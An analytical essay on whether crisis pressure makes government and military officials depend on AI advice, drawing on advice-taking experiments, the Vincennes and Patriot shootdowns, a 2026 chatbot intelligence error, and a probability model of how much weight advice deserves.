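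A 22-year-old cadet is also a poor stand-in for a senior official. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because relatively junior personnel do it, rather than people in the White House. The cadets could check most of the easy aircraft against visible features, received their advice as a single word, and faced no consequences for a mistake. A minister deciding whether to mobilise an army has nothing similar to check the advice against. The minister may also have decades of experience and great power, both of which seem to make people take less advice.

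### Officials who already work with AI

An individual's willingness to take advice may matter less once an organisation builds its work around an AI system. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to identify and select targets. With it, about 20 people in one army corps matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. With so few people, officers are less likely to form their own view of each target before seeing the system's output, so even those who usually discount advice may have no earlier judgment to compare it with.

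Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could instruct its personnel to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed a bad recommendation under such a rule would not necessarily be biased. The commanders who wrote the rule would have made the organisation dependent on the system, even if the officers privately doubted it.

Researchers have begun to test language models with serving officials in more routine work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with the Colorado officials who decide whether people qualify for unemployment benefits. These officials often have to question a worker or employer about why a job ended. A language model suggested topics to pursue and drafted questions, which the officials could edit, delete or add to. The trial used real past cases and compared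 officials who had the model with officials who worked without it.

Officials with the model did no better and were no faster than those without it in the same trial, even though they rated it highly and its questions were much better than those in the historical records. Without the control group, the agency might have credited the AI with an improvement that officials also achieved unaided. As in Hood's experiments, people's reports about an AI system were a poor guide to how much it helped them.

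The system may have made officials' work more alike. That could be useful in a benefits office, where the outcome should not depend on who handles a claim. It could be a disadvantage among a government's advisers if several of them consult the same model and then appear to have reached the same view independently. But the Colorado model did not recommend a decision, so the trial does not show how much weight officials would have given its judgment.

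Two registered studies involve officials closer to policymaking. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* is a trial that gives Sri Lankan government officials an AI system for searching and summarising policy documents and evaluations, with citations they can trace to the source. The trial could show whether easier access to evidence changes how officials use research, including whether they open the summarised documents.

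*Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* asks Italian policymakers to choose between hypothetical summaries of scientific evidence written by an AI model, by experts, or by an AI model under expert supervision. The summaries also differ in price and delivery date. The design measures stated preferences rather than the weight of advice, but it can estimate how much longer policymakers would wait to get a summary from experts instead of an AI model.

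## The argument that a crisis turns discounting into dependence

The fear that a crisis could make officials depend on AI advice they usually discount rests on five premises:

1. Officials normally give AI advice less than its benchmark weight.
2. A crisis makes their judgment hastier, harder and more consequential.
3. These conditions raise the weight they give to advice.
4. An AI adviser is available in time and sounds sure.
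5. The rise takes the weight past the benchmark.

Without the last premise, the argument shows only that officials rely on AI more in a crisis, which might improve their decisions. But officials can also become dependent if they stop distinguishing good advice from bad, even when their average reliance doesn't exceed the benchmark.

### Objections and replies

The evidence that officials discount AI advice comes mainly from 70 national security professionals and 236 cadets, who knew whether their advice came from an algorithm and had little at stake. Officials who use AI every day may discount it less, and those who receive its output inside an ordinary report may not know that AI produced it. But people discount human advice too, so hiding the source would remove only any extra distrust of machines. Even if officials don't discount AI advice, the worry about dependence remains, because officials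 who already give the advice its benchmark weight would become dependent if they gave it any more, unless the benchmark rose as well.

A crisis leaves little time to decide, but leaders may still have several days, which they can use to consult more people and slow events down. But a ship's captain or an air-defence crew may have only minutes, and so would a president who learns of incoming nuclear missiles. For most other officials, the claim that crisis decisions are difficult and high-stakes is more convincing than the claim that they are rushed.

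The claim that these conditions raise the weight of advice has the least consistent support. Hard questions probably do raise it. Haste can raise or lower it, depending partly on whether people see the advice first, and power seems to lower it. A defender can reply that officials who have no time to form a view have no opinion to weigh against the advice, so even powerful ones may follow it. That is plausible for a technical question, such as whether an object on a radar screen is a missile, but less so for whether a rival leader is bluffing, since most heads of government will have an opinion about that before anyone briefs them.

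Some AI models state their confidence fairly accurately, and developers could design an adviser to stress uncertainty. But expressions of uncertainty can disappear as information moves up a hierarchy. An analyst who reads "possibly" may write "probably", and the one-page summary for the minister may omit the qualification. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the nuclear command system, and in the sensors and conventional forces around it, may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

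Even a large rise in the weight officials give to advice may not take it past the benchmark, because officials start below the benchmark and a crisis can raise it. If haste has raised the benchmark to 0.67, an official who moves from 0.30 to 0.60 has become more accurate but still gives the advice too little weight. But if the AI system handles an unfamiliar situation worse than the official does, and the benchmark is only 0.33, a small increase from 0.30 is enough to make the same official dependent.

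### A worked estimate of the chance of attack

Suppose an official puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent and an AI system puts it at 80. The government will mobilise its army if the official's final estimate reaches 50 percent.

| Weight of advice | Final estimate | Part of the estimate that is error if the AI's figure is 30 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 38 percent | 9 points |
| 0.48 | 48.8 percent | 14.4 points |
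| 0.54 | 52.4 percent | 16.2 points |
| 1 | 80 percent | 30 points |

A weight of 0.30 is typical of judge-advisor experiments. The next two figures are the pathology experts' reliance index without and with a countdown. The rise between them may not have reflected a real change in the experts' use of advice, but a change of that size would add only 3.6 points to the official's estimate and still be enough to change whether the army mobilises.

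A rise this small changes the decision only if the threshold for action lies between 48.8 and 52.4 percent. An official who goes from giving the advice a weight of 0.30 to adopting it outright crosses every threshold between 38 and 80 percent. It therefore matters a great deal whether pressure moves many officials slightly further toward the AI's answer or makes a few of them adopt it.

The right threshold depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Fifty percent makes sense if mobilising needlessly would do as much harm as being unprepared for a real attack. For a more drastic step, such as striking first, acting mistakenly might do three times as much harm as waiting mistakenly. The threshold should then be 75 percent, and the official would reach it only by giving the advice a weight of at least 0.92. If striking mistakenly would do nine times as much harm, the threshold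 should be 90 percent, and even an official who deferred completely to the AI system would not reach it. A government can therefore limit the harm dependence does by fixing a high threshold in advance.

A weighted average is not always the right way to combine two probabilities. Suppose attacks are rare, and the official and the AI system both started from a 5 percent chance. After finding signs of an attack, the official estimates 20 percent and the AI system 80 percent. If their evidence is independent, the rules of probability give a combined estimate of 95 percent, higher than either one alone. If the AI system has seen all the official's evidence and more, and has interpreted it correctly, the official should adopt 80 percent. If the AI system instead ignored how rare attacks are and started from even odds, the combined estimate is 50 percent. An official who does not know how the AI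 system arrived at 80 percent therefore cannot know whether adopting it is dependence.

The table's last column shows how a biased AI system adds an error to the official's estimate equal to the weight multiplied by the bias. If the evidence supports only 50 percent and the system reports 80, an official who gives it a weight of 0.54 ends at 52.4 percent instead of 36.2, and mobilises. The arithmetic is the same whether an enemy planted false data, a developer deliberately tilted the system or nobody noticed a flaw in its training.

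Bias also lowers the weight that the advice deserves. If the system has bias b and the official has none, the benchmark becomes J / (J + A + b²). With J and A both equal to 1, a bias of 1 lowers the benchmark from 0.50 to 0.33. Officials who know the size and direction of the bias can subtract it, which restores the benchmark to 0.50. Those who don't know about it will give the system too much weight even if they judge everything else correctly, and every department that uses the same system will err in the same direction.

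### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of a crew rejecting a correct identification, but the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports a narrower claim. The ship's combat system, Aegis, could not identify types of aircraft, and its designers left that judgment to people. What the system did have was accurate data on the aircraft's movements, which the crew contradicted:

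| | Recorded by the ship's system near the time of firing | Reported by the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Only a code of the kind airliners use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code also came from a machine, a separate device that one operator had aimed at the airport at Bandar Abbas, which both airliners and fighters used. The device did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so it may have picked up a military plane on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and several colleagues accepted this even though the main system never showed the code.

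The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time fighting Iranian gunboats. Meanwhile, a crew member repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him. He told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Medical specialists suggested that the crew member had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who expects an attack rejects information that does not fit.

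The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. The commander of US forces in the region thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a single piece of information was unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings.

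The case counts against the idea that people under extreme stress defer to machines, since the crew gave almost no weight to correct output on their own screens. But the captain did defer strongly to an adviser. He had great confidence in his air-defence officer, who in turn trusted his subordinates, and neither man checked the false report that reached them. An official who trusted an AI system as much as the captain trusted that officer could make the same kind of mistake.

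### The Patriot shootdowns

The opposite error occurred on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

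The crew did check the classification. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault and did not reply. They had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. Most of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. This left them with little independent evidence to weigh against the machine's classification, and the missing reply seemed to confirm it.

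American instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising threats in general and paid little attention to false alarms. The crew's deference therefore began long before the minute they had to decide in. The case shows that organisations can build dependence on a machine into their procedures, but it does not show that pressure makes people depend on a machine they would normally discount.

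A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database describes a second incident, in April 2003, in which operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The pilot died. If this was crew error, it would be harder to blame on a single battery. The three groups' agreement was much weaker evidence that the aircraft was a missile if they relied on similar equipment or shared data, though it may have looked like strong confirmation.

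Crews were sometimes right to defer to the Patriot's computer. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot engagements during the invasion, which implies about 11 engagements. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the system's performance against missiles a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews. A crew that always overruled the computer would have avoided both accidents but let real missiles through. Crews needed a way to recognise when the computer was likely to be wrong, and its broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles made that harder.

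### Crisis games with experienced players

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fictional scenario, in which the players advised a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival. Whatever the players did, the rival escalated over three rounds from a diplomatic standoff to conventional strikes on the players' early-warning radars.

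The organisers randomly divided players into two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had integrated AI into its national security system. In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 percent of the players in each combined several kinds of response. Players who did not know the rival's capabilities talked more about using direct diplomacy to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding.

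Players in these games received information about a rival's AI but no advice from an AI of their own, so the games did not test whether a crisis makes experienced officials depend on AI. Even on the question CSIS did test, the games could usually detect only a very large difference with groups of about 15 people. They are more useful as a reminder that experienced people look for ways to slow a crisis down. CSIS also argues that senior leaders are unlikely to hand every decision to an algorithm. That may be true, but an official can depend on an AI system's estimate and still make the final decision.

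CSIS also argues that because wars are rare, a system that learns from past events should usually predict that a deployment of spy planes or ships will not lead to war. Dependence on AI therefore need not lead to escalation, since such a system might calm an anxious official. It might also miss the exceptional case, and an official who depended on it would then react too slowly.

A workshop by the European Leadership Network (2026), a security think tank, came closer to the crisis the argument describes. It used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The participants, including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, discussed how group dynamics, ambiguity and machine outputs affected judgment under pressure. Such discussions can suggest how officials might go wrong, but they do not measure how much officials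 depend on AI advice.

### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran shows how AI can speed up military decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven system extensively, and that it gave senior commanders information in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. They describe such systems as an important reason the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

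Faster information can leave more time for judgment. If a commander has six hours to decide, and AI cuts preparation time from five hours to ten minutes, the commander gains nearly five hours to check the information. But the commander may use that time to consider more targets instead. If the number of targets grows faster than the number of people who review them, each target gets less attention. The published accounts show the gain in speed, but not how often commanders overruled the system or how often they should have.

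The strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February shows how hard it is to assign blame to AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) presents the attack, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which identified two central failures: someone missed an analyst's note, and military computer systems did not exchange information. Those failures could have caused the strike even if nobody had deferred to an AI recommendation. Haste might have contributed to both, but that is a different problem from giving AI advice too much weight.

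A near miss that spring provides clearer evidence. In Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN revealed that an intelligence report contained the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

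Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN based its account on four people familiar with the episode, one of whom said it "almost started a war".

The chatbot strongly influenced people who never consulted it. Its mistake reached them in a familiar format, which apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. Officials who would have discounted a chatbot's answer may therefore have given this one the weight they usually give an analyst's report. This suggests that officials could come to depend on AI without changing their attitude to it, if they fail to recognise its advice. The five premises leave out this possibility. The case also shows that people in a hurry can still stop and check, although here they did so only after preparations had begun.

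### Disagreement about where the danger lies

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, October 2026) argues that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if people remain in charge and no system recommends a strike. Leaders already struggle to grasp the consequences of nuclear war, and AI could overwhelm them with warnings and images faster than they can absorb them, even if the information is accurate. In one hypothetical exercise, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement in an alarming way.

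Slovic and Lin argue that accurate facts can still lead to poor choices, and describe a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran that the United States could end sooner by dropping a nuclear weapon on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent when it would kill two million. When participants later saw both options together, support for killing two million fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 percent because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

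The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a president would do. Still, the experiment identifies a kind of influence that the weight of advice does not measure. An AI system that drafts a list of options could change a leader's choice without giving an estimate for the leader to accept or discount. There would also be no benchmark, because no measurement could establish the right answer.

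*Devil on the Shoulder*, a paper presented in June 2026, is closer to the five-premise argument. It argues that AI decision support may bias nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. That is possible, but an adviser can also speed up a decision not to act, for example by quickly showing that a warning is false.

Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected missile with those of earlier launches, or recognise that a faulty sensor has caused the alarm. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce the number of false missile tracks that the US Space Force receives. If such systems work, their advice deserves more weight than an unaided operator's first impression, and officials who discount it could cause a disaster. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than understanding why it happened,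 which requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. An official might therefore be right to accept an AI system's answer on whether a missile is in the air, but not on whether a war has begun.

Others think the focus on AI is misplaced. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that concern about AI in nuclear decisions has spread from universities to the United Nations, the US Congress and summits between the United States and China, but argues that the danger lies in human decisions. Slovic and Lin would agree that people remain responsible. The practical disagreement is whether changing how officials receive AI advice would make much difference compared with limiting what any leader can do in a hurry. Slovic and Lin favour institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their worst impulses, and these could work whether or not AI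 advice is the cause.

### Recording one's own judgment first

Officials could write down their own estimate before seeing the AI system's. In the attack example, a written figure of 20 percent would show that an official who ends at 52.4 percent has moved by more than 32 percentage points, and colleagues could ask what information the AI system had that justified the change. Without a record, the official might come to believe they had thought the chances were about even all along. With records from many decisions, a government could also calculate how much weight its officials give to AI advice and, where the outcome becomes known, how much they should have given it.

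The main drawback is that people who form their own view first tend to discount advice, so recording a judgment could protect officials from dependence but make them worse at using a system that is more accurate than they are. It would help most when officials know enough to make a reasonable first estimate. It would fail if the briefing they read beforehand contained the AI system's conclusions, as the report on the Chinese ship did, because their first judgment would then already reflect the advice.

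A Patriot crew with one minute to decide has little time to record anything. It could instead agree beforehand, when it has time to think, on how to tell a real missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and on when it could safely wait a few seconds. Such rules are a first judgment about a type of situation.

### Showing the adviser's track record

Showing officials how often the AI system has been right should help them calculate a benchmark, and people do give more weight to advisers with better records. But participants in the moving-dots experiments still discounted advice when they knew exactly how accurate the adviser was. The system's record may also come from routine questions, which are a poor guide to how accurate it will be in a surprise attack.

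An overall accuracy rate can be misleading even on the right kind of question. Suppose a warning system detects 95 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days without one. Its overall accuracy is about 99 percent. But if an attack comes on only one day in 10,000, about 99 out of 100 warnings will be false. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 20, about 83 percent of the system's warnings will be correct. The official needs to know the system's detection and false-alarm rates, and must then judge how likely an attack was before the warning.

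For rare events, the record may also be too short to give a reliable error rate. If the Patriot made two mistakes in 11 engagements, standard statistical methods put its underlying error rate between about 2 and 52 percent. A display that gave only 18 percent would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. Simulated attacks could supply more cases, but they would show only how the system handles situations that its testers thought of.

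### Consulting several AI systems

Asking several AI systems reduces random errors if the systems make different mistakes. Let A be the error variance of each of n systems, and let r be the correlation between any two systems' errors. The error variance of their average is

A × (r + (1 − r) / n)

Averaging the advice of five systems reduces the error variance from A to 0.20A if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.8, which might arise if the systems learned from similar data or read the same intelligence, the variance falls only to 0.84A. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all five share.

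Consulting several systems could even increase dependence. Suppose five systems each put the chance of attack at 80 percent, while an official who is as accurate as any one of them puts it at 20 percent. If the official weights all six estimates equally, the final estimate is 70 percent, because the systems have a combined weight of five sixths, or 0.83. That is the benchmark if all the errors are independent. If the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another but none with the official's, the systems' average should get a weight of only 0.54, and the final estimate should be about 53 percent. Agreement among the five systems may therefore lead an official to take a step that their evidence does not justify.

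Disagreement among AI systems would be more useful than agreement, because it shows a hurried official that the answer is doubtful and where to look. Governments could make disagreement more informative by choosing systems from different developers and giving them different evidence. A human adviser who has not seen the AI output would provide a further check, though this would cause some delay.

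### Checking the reports that would change the decision

In the case of the Chinese ship, officials avoided a mistake by looking at the evidence behind the report, but they could not do this for every report in a war. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said of the Vincennes that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. He recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, especially those that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire.

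The same rule could apply to AI advice. Suppose an official puts the chance of attack at 20 percent and would mobilise at 50 percent. An AI estimate of 30 percent does not need urgent checking, because the official would not mobilise even after accepting it in full. An estimate of 80 percent could change the decision, so someone should trace it to its sources before the army moves. Checking only estimates that could change the decision takes less time than checking everything, and it focuses on the advice most likely to cause harm if it is wrong. It would not catch false reassurance when the official was already inclined to wait, so a government that feared missing an attack would also need to check some of the advice that agreed with it.
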